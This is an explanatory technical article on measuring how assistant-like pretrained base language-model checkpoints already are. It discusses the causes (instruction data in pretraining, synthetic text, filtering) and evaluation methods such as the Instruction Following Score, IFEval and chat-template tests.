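# Measuring how assistant-like a pretrained base checkpoint already is

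## Why some base checkpoints behave like assistants

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Developers first fit the model to general text, which is called pretraining, and later turn it into a chatbot through post-training. A base checkpoint is the set of weights saved between these two stages, which some developers publish. Many recent base checkpoints answer questions and respond to chat markup, and some decline harmful requests, although base checkpoints are traditionally described as only able to continue a document. The obvious place to look for the cause is their training text, which has changed considerably according to developers' own reports.

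### From text predictor to chatbot

Pretraining trains a network to predict the next token. The network takes in a passage and outputs probabilities for the next token, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. NVIDIA used 20 trillion for its largest recent open model, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It favoured variety over the first 15 trillion. Over the last 5 trillion, it switched to text it rated higher in quality and cut the learning rate, which scales each adjustment, from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

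Many developers treat a late stretch of this kind as a separate stage called mid-training, with a falling learning rate and a richer mix of data, but the boundary between pretraining and mid-training varies. NVIDIA counts its last 5 trillion tokens as the second phase of pretraining, while Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a main run of 30 trillion tokens followed by 3.55 trillion of mid-training. A "base checkpoint" often includes both stages, so users can't tell from the name alone whether the weights come from before or after the richer data.

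Post-training comes next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three methods: supervised fine-tuning on example instructions with good responses, preference tuning towards the answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. The resulting chat or reasoning model is the post-trained sibling of the base checkpoint.

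Lambert shows the difference by giving two models the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base checkpoint, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continues with George W. Bush and, in the same sentence, moves on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. It then mentions an executive order dated September 1 and a deadline under an internet gambling law, followed by what looks like a stray search query about plant-variety treaties and a statement that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, gives one sentence naming Bush and another with the dates of his two terms, then stops.

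Both outputs contain the right name, but the first reads like leftover text from a web page and the second like a reply to somebody. The fragment is also fairly easy for the base checkpoint, because a text predictor tends to finish an incomplete sentence. After a full question, a pure text predictor might just as well produce four more questions, as on a quiz page.

A model trained only to predict the next token can still respond helpfully to an instruction. If its training text contains enough instructions followed by helpful responses, then a helpful response is the likely continuation of an instruction, and a good predictor will produce one. Instruction contamination is the presence in pretraining text of instruction-response pairs, chatbot dialogues or similar data that teach assistant behaviour. Developers often include this data deliberately, although the word "contamination" suggests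 an accident.

### Instruction data that developers add on purpose

The clearest demonstration is an experiment by Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) in *Instruction Pre-Training*. They started from 200 million web texts, about 100 billion tokens, and had a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model write instruction-response pairs for a fifth of them. They attached the resulting 200 million pairs, about 10 billion tokens, to their source texts. They changed nothing else, so the objective was still next-token prediction, with the loss computed on every token. Their 500-million-parameter model averaged 46.6 on general benchmarks, against 47.1 for Pythia-1B, an older model with about twice the parameters and three times the training tokens. It also improved faster during ordinary instruction tuning. A developer could truthfully say this checkpoint was trained only by next-token prediction, but that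 description would mislead readers because it leaves out the instruction data.

Alibaba's Qwen team did the same with a widely used model family. In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote that, as with earlier Qwen models, they had integrated "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining to improve in-context learning and instruction following. They didn't state how much they used, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a tiny fraction of the corpus or as much as a tenth.

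In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA lists three categories of synthetic "SFT-style" data in the pretraining mixture, covering general topics, science and code, and says the mixture includes reasoning datasets. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training.) The larger Ultra model has the same three categories. NVIDIA added more SFT-style data in the final 33 billion tokens of Ultra's pretraining, which extend the length of text the model can handle to a million tokens.

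In the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), head of pretraining at the American developer Arcee AI, gives two reasons for training a model on data that resembles post-training data before post-training begins. First, the model learns the shape of conversations and the tasks it will later meet from the start. Second, many current models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several hundred sub-networks. A sudden change of data at the start of post-training can overload some sub-networks and leave others with too few tokens, and earlier training on similar data makes that change less abrupt.

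Developers also reuse each other's data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an Italian model whose pretraining data included an SFT-style dataset published by NVIDIA, with the stated aim of improving instruction following and reasoning. NVIDIA had generated parts of that dataset with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, so the Italian model was pretrained partly on text from two Chinese companies' models.

### Text that chat models write

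A developer who adds no instruction dataset to the pretraining corpus may still have a chat model write part of it. The Qwen reports show this practice growing. Yang and colleagues mention, without detail, that Qwen models synthesised pretraining data for Qwen2. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) names the models that generated such data for Qwen2.5 as Qwen2-72B-Instruct and its mathematical counterpart, both post-trained. Qwen2-Instruct models also scored candidate texts for quality, so chat models influenced the selection of human writing too. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports "trillions of text tokens" of synthetic data, in formats that include textbooks, question-answering and instructions.

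NVIDIA used Qwen3 chat models for similar work on Nemotron 3 Ultra. One turned statements from encyclopedia articles into short-answer and multiple-choice questions. Another wrote 5.4 million summaries of court cases, and a reasoning model wrote chains of thought for questions about moral scenarios. One incentive is higher benchmark scores. When NVIDIA added the encyclopedia questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training, accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 40.24 to 50.16.

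The volume of synthetic text is a poor guide to the amount of instruction contamination, however. Most of the 8 trillion synthetic tokens used to train Arcee's Trinity Large are rephrased web text, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). A rephrased article may carry a chat model's wording, but it doesn't contain requests and replies, so it shouldn't be assumed to have the same effect as question-and-answer text.

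The training stage a checkpoint comes from also matters. *K2-V2* (2025) used mostly natural text in a pretraining run of about 12 trillion tokens, then more synthetic data in mid-training. Checkpoints from before and after that change could behave quite differently, and either may appear as "base" on a download page.

### Chatbot transcripts on the web

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon began to paste its answers into forums, blogs and code repositories. Any later web scrape collects some of those answers. This is the only route to assistant-like behavior that nobody chose, and it is the least documented. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) suspected that such text was the cause when two base checkpoints from after ChatGPT's release declined harmful requests in a chatbot's phrasing. They added that they had not shown this conclusively,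 and an older checkpoint with web text from before November 2022 also refused, though in a different style.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests, without measuring it, that chatbot output probably makes up a small amount of a pre-2023 pool of Common Crawl (the large public web scrape) and a growing share of the web since. A developer's honest assurance that it added no instruction data therefore cannot rule out instruction contamination in a recent scrape.

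Microsoft AI is the exception among large developers because it used no text from language models in the pretraining of MAI-Thinking-1. It also tried to find and remove AI-generated pages from the sources it collected, though it doesn't claim to have removed them all. It avoided open-source training datasets, the route by which such text passed from NVIDIA to EngGPT2. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* lists synthetic text under post-training.

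A checkpoint from this recipe would be a useful control for the tests of assistant behaviour, but its training data would still differ from that of older base checkpoints. Singh points out that web text makes up only about 15% of Microsoft's mixture, compared with roughly 85% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Code and science have replaced most of the web text.

### Safety filtering

Developers also filter text out of pretraining data. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) reports doing this to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that its "considerable safety filtering" is meant to make harmful output less likely from both the pretrained and fine-tuned checkpoints. Microsoft AI also describes its datasets as safety-filtered. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes narrower filtering, for personal information and other sensitive data,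 which is a weaker reason to expect any change in how the base checkpoint responds to requests.

Filtering the training data could make a base model more likely to refuse. Suppose a filter removes the pages on which someone asks how to build a bomb and gets instructions. In the remaining pages, such a question is more often followed by a warning or a refusal, so a model trained on them assigns refusals a higher probability. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. A commenter under the post by Kissane and colleagues proposed filtering as the main explanation for Gemma 2, then withdrew the comment because the older checkpoint also refused, but maintained that filtering could be a large part of the explanation for newer models. Filtering differs from instruction contamination because it adds no instructions, so a checkpoint could tend to refuse because of a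 filter and still be very bad at answering questions.

Google trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 by distillation. At each position, the small model learned to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas ordinary pretraining rewards only the token that actually came next. If the larger model tends to answer prompts, the small one can learn that tendency from ordinary text. Distillation can therefore make a checkpoint behave like an assistant even if its corpus contains no instructions, but it is unknown whether this happened in Gemma 2.

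### Instruction contamination and benchmark contamination

In most of the machine-learning literature, "contamination" means benchmark contamination, in which test questions leak into the training text, letting the model answer from memory and inflating its scores on those tests. Instruction contamination instead changes how the model continues instructions in general, including instructions nobody has written before.

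Test-set contamination and instruction contamination also need different remedies, and a corpus can be free of the first while containing a lot of the second. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA generated large quantities of questions and answers from the training portions of public benchmarks and kept the test portions out. This is proper by the usual standard, but it is still instruction contamination on a large scale. In a trial over 100 billion tokens, the new data raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, while the mathematics average barely moved (87.6 to 87.9). A search for leaked test questions is not designed to find instruction data, and a developer's statement that it "decontaminated" its corpus doesn't show whether it removed instructions. The Gemma team, for example, makes this statement about evaluation sets, in a separate clause from its safety filtering.

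### Who needs the measurement

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning directly to a base checkpoint have the most need to know what the checkpoint had already learned, because they often want to know what the reinforcement learning taught. Microsoft AI stresses that its model learned to reason "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces", a claim that is meaningful only because the company kept those traces out beforehand. The same training curve from a checkpoint such as Nemotron 3 Super, which had reasoning datasets in its pretraining mix, would support a much weaker conclusion, since the reinforcement learning may have brought out habits that were already there.

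Model diffing, the comparison of a base checkpoint with its post-trained version, has the same problem. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) presents evidence that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms that the base checkpoint already has. Those mechanisms may have grown out of ordinary human text, or out of worked solutions that someone added to the mid-training data. Either result would be interesting, but they are very different discoveries. Kissane and colleagues learned of this problem only after publication, when a reader commented that the pretraining data of modern models may be filtered or partly synthetic. They added it to their limitations.

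Every assistant habit is a defect for users who only want a text predictor, for example to continue a story in its author's voice or to sample the range of things people write.

None of these people can rely on the technical reports alone, which vary in detail from NVIDIA's named datasets to Qwen2's single sentence, so they have to test the weights. The tests measure five things. The simplest is the answering rate, the share of bare prompts that the checkpoint answers instead of continuing the text. A bare prompt is an instruction with no template, role label, system prompt or example around it. Template tests put the instruction inside a chat template, the fixed markup that separates user turns from assistant turns, and check whether the output changes. The refusal rate is the share of requests the checkpoint declines, counted separately for harmful and harmless requests. Output diversity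 is how many different continuations a prompt can lead to. Researchers often express it as the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average per-token entropy, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Persona tests measure how readily the checkpoint writes in the voice of a helpful AI character, and how readily it drops that voice when the text calls for another.

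## Whether the checkpoint answers an instruction or continues it

To measure an answering rate, a tester needs a set of bare prompts and a rule for deciding which outputs count as answers. The rule is the harder part. Anyone can sort fifty outputs by eye, but a test with thousands of prompts needs a program to sort them, and the program's mistakes directly affect the score.

### The Instruction Following Score

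*Becoming self-instruct* (AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Writer, introduces the Instruction Following Score (IFS) to test whether a model of unknown training, used through an interface, has been instruction-tuned. Knowledge benchmarks might not show this, since a lightly tuned model can have about as much knowledge as its base checkpoint, but the way the model replies should. IFS therefore measures only whether the output reads like a reply, regardless of the reply's quality.

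They took the first instruction and response from each dialogue in OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats, joined them into one text, and cut it at different points. A cut at the boundary between them gives back the original pair. A cut inside the instruction leaves a fragment such as "What is the difference between HTML" on the left and the rest of the text on the right.

The left-hand pieces became 7,340 test prompts, roughly half of them complete and half cut off. The right-hand pieces became training data for a classifier based on BERT, a small language model that researchers often use for sorting text. Clean responses were labeled "answer-like", and the tails of instructions, with or without a response after them, were labeled "continuation-like". For example, "it fly so fast? The fastest flying bird is the peregrine falcon" is continuation-like because it begins by finishing a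 question. "When onions are cut, they release a chemical called sulfuric acid" is answer-like, even though its chemistry is dubious.

To score a model, the tester runs it on every prompt, passes the outputs to the classifier and computes

IFS = answer-like outputs ÷ all outputs.

AlShikh and colleagues formally define the measure as the share of all outputs that are answer-like, which has a maximum of 1, although their introduction describes it as the ratio of answer-like to continuation-like outputs. They also report the share separately for cut-off and complete prompts.

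Cut-off prompts distinguish an assistant from a text predictor better than complete questions do. On the web, an answer often follows a question, so a good text predictor and an assistant may write the same thing after a complete question. But after the fragment "What is the difference between HTML", a text predictor finishes the sentence with something like "and JavaScript?". An assistant treats any prompt as a user's message, so it replies that the question seems incomplete and requests the rest.

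Suppose a tester uses 100 complete and 100 cut-off prompts, and the score is the share of all 200 outputs that are answer-like. A checkpoint that gives answer-like outputs to 50 complete prompts and 19 cut-off ones scores 69/200, or 0.345. A chat model that gives them to 97 and 80 scores 177/200, or 0.885. A second checkpoint that gives them to 68 and 1 also scores 0.345, but it answers complete prompts more often than the first and continues nearly every cut-off prompt. The two separate rates are more informative than their average because they show this difference.

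The pairs 50 and 19, and 97 and 80, are the real results for Meta's LLaMA-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4. These are some of the published scores:

| Model | Instruction-tuned | IFS | Cut-off prompts | Complete prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | no | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| RedPajama-3B | no | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-7B | no | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 | no | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| text-davinci-003 | yes | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
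| GPT-4 | yes | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | yes | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The base checkpoints other than GPT-2 gave answer-like outputs to 42% to 50% of complete prompts and to fewer than a fifth of cut-off ones. Writer's own base models fall in the same range. A newer checkpoint that answers half of a set of complete questions is therefore not unusual. Continuing cut-off prompts does not show that a checkpoint has had little assistant training, since the instruction-tuned text-davinci-003 still continued most of them.

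### Errors in the score

GPT-2 is an outlier. It outscored text-davinci-003, even though OpenAI released it in 2019, years before ChatGPT, and without any instruction tuning. It also scored almost the same on both kinds of prompt. Taken literally, the result means GPT-2 treated two-thirds of all broken sentences as messages from a user, which is very hard to believe.

The classifier's published error rates can't explain this. On held-out pieces of OpenAssistant text, it recognised 92.5% of the real responses, and 98.3% of the texts it labelled answer-like were real responses. Its overall accuracy was 97.0%, which together with the other two figures implies that it mislabelled about 0.8% of continuations. If *p* is the true share of answers, the measured score should then be about

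0.925*p* + 0.008(1 − *p*).

Under this formula no model can score above 0.925, but GPT-4 reached 0.97 on complete prompts. If GPT-2 continued nearly all the fragments, it should have scored close to zero on them. So the error rates measured on chopped-up human dialogues don't apply to the text that models write.

One possible reason is that AlShikh and colleagues trained the classifier on the right-hand pieces without the prompts. The classifier may therefore count it as an answer when an output ignores the fragment and starts a fresh, tidy sentence about something else. This could substantially raise the score of a rambling model such as GPT-2.

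The other possibility is a clerical mistake, and the paper appears to contain one. Its baseline table lists LLaMA-13B at 0.81 and LLaMA-33B at 0.74, which would put both near the chat models. A separate table compares bare prompts with two versions of the prompt format from Stanford's Alpaca project, one with the full wrapper around the instruction and one with only its ending. There the same two models score 0.31 and 0.33 on bare prompts, and these are almost certainly the correct scores. The higher scores exactly match the runs with the Alpaca ending, including the separate results for cut-off and complete prompts, so somebody probably copied the wrong rows. GPT-2's results for cut-off and complete prompts are nearly equal, which resembles the rows with Alpaca formatting, but the paper has no second run of GPT-2 to check against.

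Adding the extra text to the prompt raised the three LLaMA scores by 0.40 to 0.54 (0.5 to 0.6 in the paper's prose). This is an early example of an elicitation gap, the difference between a score with helpful prompting and the same score on bare prompts. An answering rate quoted without the exact prompt could be off by that much.

The classifier's training data also has no class for an output that answers the question and then runs on into a new one, a weakness that matters more for current checkpoints than it did in 2023. Base checkpoints often do this because they haven't been trained to stop after answering, and it's unclear how the classifier would label such outputs. A tester can avoid the problem by judging only the text before the first new question, as long as they set that rule in advance.

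### How quickly a model learns to answer

AlShikh and colleagues also tracked the score while they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on about 410,000 examples from GPT4All, a dataset of chatbot responses. The score levelled off between 0.90 and 0.95 after roughly 8,000 examples, about 2% of the set.

The models learned to reply before they picked up a chatbot's neutrality. The team wrote 100 questions about preferences, such as whether cats or dogs make the better pet, and used GPT-3.5-turbo to count the responses that laid out the options or declined to pick a side. Most of the increase in this count came after the 8,000-example mark, and it continued long after the answering score had flattened.

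The curve shows that a checkpoint may need little instruction data to reach a high answering rate. Cheng and colleagues' pretraining corpus contained 200 million instruction-response pairs, 25,000 times as many. The comparison is loose because fine-tuning concentrates its examples at the end of training, while pretraining scatters them among other text. Still, two checkpoints trained on very different amounts of instruction data could both be on the plateau, with answering rates too similar to reveal the difference.

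### Few measurements of recent checkpoints

These scores are out of date, because LLaMA, davinci and GPT-2 all come from before developers routinely added instruction data to pretraining. No one appears to have published IFS scores for a checkpoint from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have counted answers from Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3-Base, but those experiments were about chat templates.

More often, papers assume the answer without testing it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states that base models "do not reliably follow zero-shot instructions" and so shows Llama 3.1 8B three worked examples before each question. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking a failure to follow the instruction for a failure at the task, but it doesn't measure how often the checkpoint would have followed the instruction without the examples.

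*BLEUBERI* (2025) reports from a reading of outputs that its base model "often fails" to follow instructions. It also gives a reason not to detect assistant behaviour by searching for stock phrases. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B opened 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!" and Qwen2.5-7B opened 27.1% that way, but the phrase is rare in the outputs of the Qwen base checkpoints. A search for it would therefore miss a base checkpoint that answers without it, and would exaggerate the difference that post-training makes.

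Developers' own comparisons don't test whether a base model answers an instruction or continues it. *No Second Run* (2026) compares seven recent base models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and two Nemotron models, on 13 benchmarks of common sense, reasoning, code, mathematics and science. This selection is normal for a base checkpoint, but the results don't show whether any of the seven will answer a bare question.

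### Checking whether the output obeys the instruction

A checkpoint may respond to an instruction but ignore what it asked for. IFEval (Zhou et al., 2023) tests whether a model follows constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit, a required keyword or an output format. It contains 541 prompts with 834 such constraints in total, according to *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training* (2026).

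Researchers usually report four scores, or their average, as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) does. The prompt-level scores count a prompt as passed only if the output satisfies all its constraints, while the instruction-level scores count each constraint separately. Each level has a strict score, which uses the unchanged output, and a loose score, which also counts an output that passes after a program removes some formatting or an opening or closing line. The loose score keeps a model from failing just because it said "Sure, here it is" first.

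*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to base models, with a reward for satisfying constraints, and reports that Llama 3.1 8B then scores 88.2 on IFEval and Qwen2.5-7B scores 87.8. It leaves the base models' scores before this training blank because they have no chat template, so readers can't tell how much the training added. It does give starting scores for post-trained models, including its post-trained Qwen2.5, which rose from 74.7 to 89.1.

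IFEval doesn't require a template, because its checks need only an output. *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran it on Qwen3.5-4B-Base before any further training, using the same official code and settings as for the post-trained version. This is good practice, because differences in test settings then can't explain a difference between the two models' results.

The most informative IFEval scores for base models come from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, by Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026). These finance researchers wanted models that know nothing about events after a given date, so that they could test stock-market predictions fairly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in chronological order on a trillion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, and saved a checkpoint for each year from 2013 to 2024. They added instruction datasets only afterwards,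 in fine-tuning. The base checkpoints therefore give a rare estimate of how a model scores on IFEval when the only instruction data it has seen was already on the web.

| IFEval score, % | Base, 2013–2020 | Base, 2021–2024 | Fine-tuned, 2013–2020 | Fine-tuned, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt level, strict | 17.14 | 15.40 | 20.05 | 23.05 |
| Prompt level, loose | 18.31 | 16.43 | 21.16 | 23.62 |
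| Instruction level, strict | 29.70 | 28.02 | 33.42 | 37.85 |
| Instruction level, loose | 31.25 | 29.27 | 34.60 | 38.80 |

Even the early base checkpoints satisfied every constraint in about one in six prompts. Much of this is probably luck. A model that rambles until it hits the output limit will satisfy a minimum length, and most text on any subject avoids a given forbidden word. The four IFEval scores for the early base checkpoints average 24.1, within a point of the 25.0 that Kelly and colleagues measured for ChronoGPT-Instruct, a smaller model with instruction tuning. An IFEval average in the twenties therefore doesn't indicate instruction contamination.

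The later base checkpoints had seen more recent web text, including some from after the release of ChatGPT, and scored slightly lower. This is weak evidence against the idea that chatbot transcripts on the web are enough to make a checkpoint follow instructions. The later group includes checkpoints from 2021 and 2022, which can have seen almost no ChatGPT output, and a single run on 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points at these scores, close to the size of the drop. Pasted transcripts could also teach a model to answer questions without teaching it to count words. Measuring how often the checkpoints answer bare prompts would test the idea more directly, and anyone could do this because Kelly and colleagues have published the checkpoints.

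Models appear to need much more training to obey detailed constraints than to reply at all. Kelly and colleagues fine-tuned on roughly 540,000 examples, half of them devoted to following instructions precisely, but the average for the later checkpoints rose only from 22.3 to 30.8. LLaMA needed only 8,000 examples to answer nearly everything. The ratio between these counts means little because the models and training methods differ (Kelly and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights), but *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* supports the same conclusion. It compared several ways of choosing a small, high-quality subset of instruction data, and training on the full dataset consistently gave the best IFEval results.

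A base checkpoint could score high on IFEval but follow few other kinds of constraints if its mid-training included data made to resemble the test. Kelly and colleagues' fine-tuning data included up to 270,000 such examples from a public dataset. IFBench, a newer test with different constraints, helps to detect this problem. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the post-trained OLMo 2 model scored 61.7 on IFEval and 16.7 on IFBench before its extra training, and Tülu 3 scored 81.1 and 25.2. A large gap alone proves little because IFBench may simply be harder, but a base checkpoint with a much wider gap than its peers would deserve suspicion.

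The wording of prompts also affects scores. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on varied versions of the IFEval prompts. The top-scoring open model fell from 92.1 on the original set to 71.0 on a stricter measure over ten versions, and a weaker one fell from 58.0 to 22.2. Base checkpoints could well be even more sensitive, since small changes in wording can alter what kind of document the prompt seems to come from. Run-to-run variation should be a smaller worry for people who hold the weights. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EUREKA*, found 14% disagreement on a sample of IFEval across three identical runs of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but almost none for Llama 3 70B.

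### Instructional accuracy

Program checks only work when the instruction contains something a program can check. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) used plainer instructions, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym". They were studying how models represent instructions internally, so they first had to measure whether a model was following the instruction. Their measure, instructional accuracy, is the share of outputs that are the right type for the instruction, whether or not they are correct. If the instruction is to give the comparative of "cold", the correct answer is "colder", but "warmer" also counts because it is a comparative adjective.

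For tasks with many acceptable answers, Bigoulaeva and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-nano, as a judge. It received the instruction, the output and a description of the accepted type of answer, such as a comparative adjective or the name of a colour. It then replied yes or no to whether the output was of that type, regardless of whether it was correct. They applied the measure to OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, each as a base checkpoint and after two stages of post-training. Most of the models scored above 50% on most of the eight tasks.

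That threshold is low for a claim that a model follows instructions, and on some tasks the measure doesn't distinguish an answer from a continuation. On the antonym task, for example, any ordinary English adjective has the right type. If the query is "cold", a text predictor may continue it as a list with "wet". The judge should accept "wet", even though the instruction had no effect on the output. An output of "colder" on the comparative task is much harder to explain as a list.

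Bigoulaeva and colleagues paired instructions that share the same queries, so a model gets "cold" once with a request for the comparative and once with a request for the antonym. If the output changes from "colder" to "hot", the model must be using the instruction. A tester could filter out most accidental matches by scoring a pair as a success only when both outputs have the right type and differ from each other.

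Kelly and colleagues note that, according to others' work, model judges tend to prefer their own outputs, longer answers, and answers in a particular position when they compare two. They also cite a finding that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt, can reach top scores on popular benchmarks scored by model judges. Asking the judge a narrow yes-or-no question about a single output removes the position bias and leaves less room for a preference for length. It's still necessary to check a sample by hand, ideally a separate one for each checkpoint, because GPT-2's IFS shows how badly an automatic scorer can do on outputs unlike those its makers tested it on.

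### Why answering, obeying and being correct need separate scores

Consider a prompt that asks for the capital of Australia in one word, in capital letters.

| Output | Answers | Obeys | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANBERRA | yes | yes | yes |
| SYDNEY | yes | yes | no |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | yes | no | yes |
| Now name the capital of Austria. | no | no | no |

An accuracy score counts both "SYDNEY" and the new question about Austria as zero, but they are nearly opposite results when measuring how assistant-like a checkpoint is. The model that writes "SYDNEY" is answering the user but lacks a fact. The other model may know the fact, but it has continued the quiz instead of answering.

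An output can also satisfy a constraint without answering the instruction. If the only constraint is to avoid commas, a checkpoint that responds with the question about Austria passes. An IFEval score for a base checkpoint can therefore include outputs that answer nothing, and a tester who wants to exclude them has to check for an answer first.

Even models with plenty of post-training can score differently on following the answer format and on answering correctly. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) asked models to choose from a fixed set of conclusions about medical evidence, and recorded how often the answer field contained exactly one of the allowed options. OpenBioLLM 8B never did this, and several Llama models did so less than 60% of the time. Averaged over the models, only 58.1% of the valid answers were correct, so much of the failure was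 about medicine and better formatting would not have fixed it.

Mixing answers with continuations can distort a base checkpoint's scores on ordinary benchmarks. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, Yao and colleagues report 47.0% for Qwen3.5-4B-Base and 75.6% for its post-trained sibling. Their scoring gives no credit for an empty or failed output, so the 29-point gap combines any advantage the sibling has in science with any points the base checkpoint loses by not producing a usable answer. Under a day of automated post-training raised the base checkpoint to 69.6%. Without a count of the unusable outputs, this gain is not enough to support the conclusion that the base checkpoint already had much of the knowledge.

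Scoring can also penalise correct answers for their form. A program that requires an exact match with "Canberra" marks "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as an error, and a base checkpoint that answers and then keeps writing is especially likely to fail this way. For questions with a known answer, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes replacing this kind of matching with a small classifier. That may suit the untidy outputs of base checkpoints better, but the classifier would first need to be tested on them.

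## How the checkpoint responds to chat templates

Most chat templates mark the turns of a conversation with special tokens, vocabulary entries reserved for markup. After the user's message, the template opens an assistant turn for the model to fill.

A base checkpoint's training text may have included its chat-tuned sibling's template many times or never, so the checkpoint's output inside that template gives some indication of what the text contained. But the template also makes the prompt look like a conversation with an assistant, where an answer is the likely continuation. A good text predictor will write one even if nobody added instruction data to its corpus. A run in a single template can't show whether an answer comes from such training data or from the layout alone.

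### A four-way test

A tester can make some progress by giving the checkpoint the same prompts in four formats.

| Format | What the checkpoint receives | What a high answering rate suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | The instruction alone | Answering is its usual way to continue an instruction |
| Plain labels | "User:" before the instruction and "Assistant:" after it, in ordinary text | It recognises a written dialogue |
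| Sibling's template | The markup of its post-trained sibling, with the special tokens | It may have met this markup in training |
| Another family's template | The markup of an unrelated developer's chat models | It treats any markup of this kind as a conversation |

The other family's template is a control. If the checkpoint answers equally often in both templates, its answers in the sibling's template are no evidence that it has learned that specific markup. A clear advantage for the sibling's template would suggest that it has, but the advantage could partly reflect tokenization. The sibling's markers are single tokens, while the other family's markers are usually missing from the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits them into brackets and letters. An extra run with the sibling's markers split the same way would show how much the special tokens contribute.

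Templates can also add text the tester didn't intend. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) reports that the template of Dream-7B, a model built from Qwen2.5-7B, includes the message "You are a helpful assistant" by default. That message alone can make an answer more likely, so the tester should remove it or add it to every format except the bare prompt.

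For each output, the tester should record whether the model answers the instruction, whether it ends its turn, whether it copies role labels into its text, and whether it writes further user turns. The model ends its turn if it produces the end-of-turn marker, or at least the end-of-document token, before it reaches the output limit. Inference software often strips these tokens from the returned text, so saving the raw token IDs is safer.

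Copied labels appear as a stray "assistant" at the start of an answer or a column of repeated role names, and suggest that the checkpoint hasn't learned how the markup works. Further user turns written by the checkpoint are harder to see because chat software normally stops at the first end-of-turn marker, so the tester has to let some runs continue past it. A checkpoint that answers, closes the turn and then writes a plausible follow-up from the user is continuing a transcript, which is correct behaviour for a text predictor. A tester who measured only how often the checkpoint answers would miss this.

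About 500 prompts are enough for most purposes. With that many, the standard error of a rate is at most 2.2 percentage points, and the differences between formats can be much larger. In the Instruction Following Score experiments, for example, adding an instruction format raised LLaMA's scores by 40 points or more.

### Answering rates on mathematical questions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran much of this test in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* to find out what base checkpoints could already do before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had made its reasoning model R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, and other groups were trying to reproduce the result with Qwen2.5 base checkpoints.

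The six models tested were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base. Each received 500 competition problems from the MATH training set. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each output took the form of an answer or continued the text, regardless of its quality.

There were three prompt conditions: the bare question, the "R1 template" and the "Qwen-Math template". The R1 template, from DeepSeek's work, is ordinary text that describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers. It puts the question after a "User" label and ends with an "Assistant" label and a tag that opens the thinking. The Qwen-Math template uses the special tokens of Qwen's chat models and a system message that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box.

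The Qwen2.5 checkpoints did best on bare prompts, with an answering rate of 100%. Llama and both DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than with bare prompts. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest bare-prompt rate, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". It is also by far the largest of the six, with 685 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't make a checkpoint answer questions.

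No checkpoint was tested in all four formats of the fuller test. Qwen2.5 was tested with its own family's markup but not with another family's special tokens, while Llama and DeepSeek were tested with Qwen's markup but not their own. The experiment therefore can't show whether Llama-3.1-8B would have answered more often in its own sibling's template.

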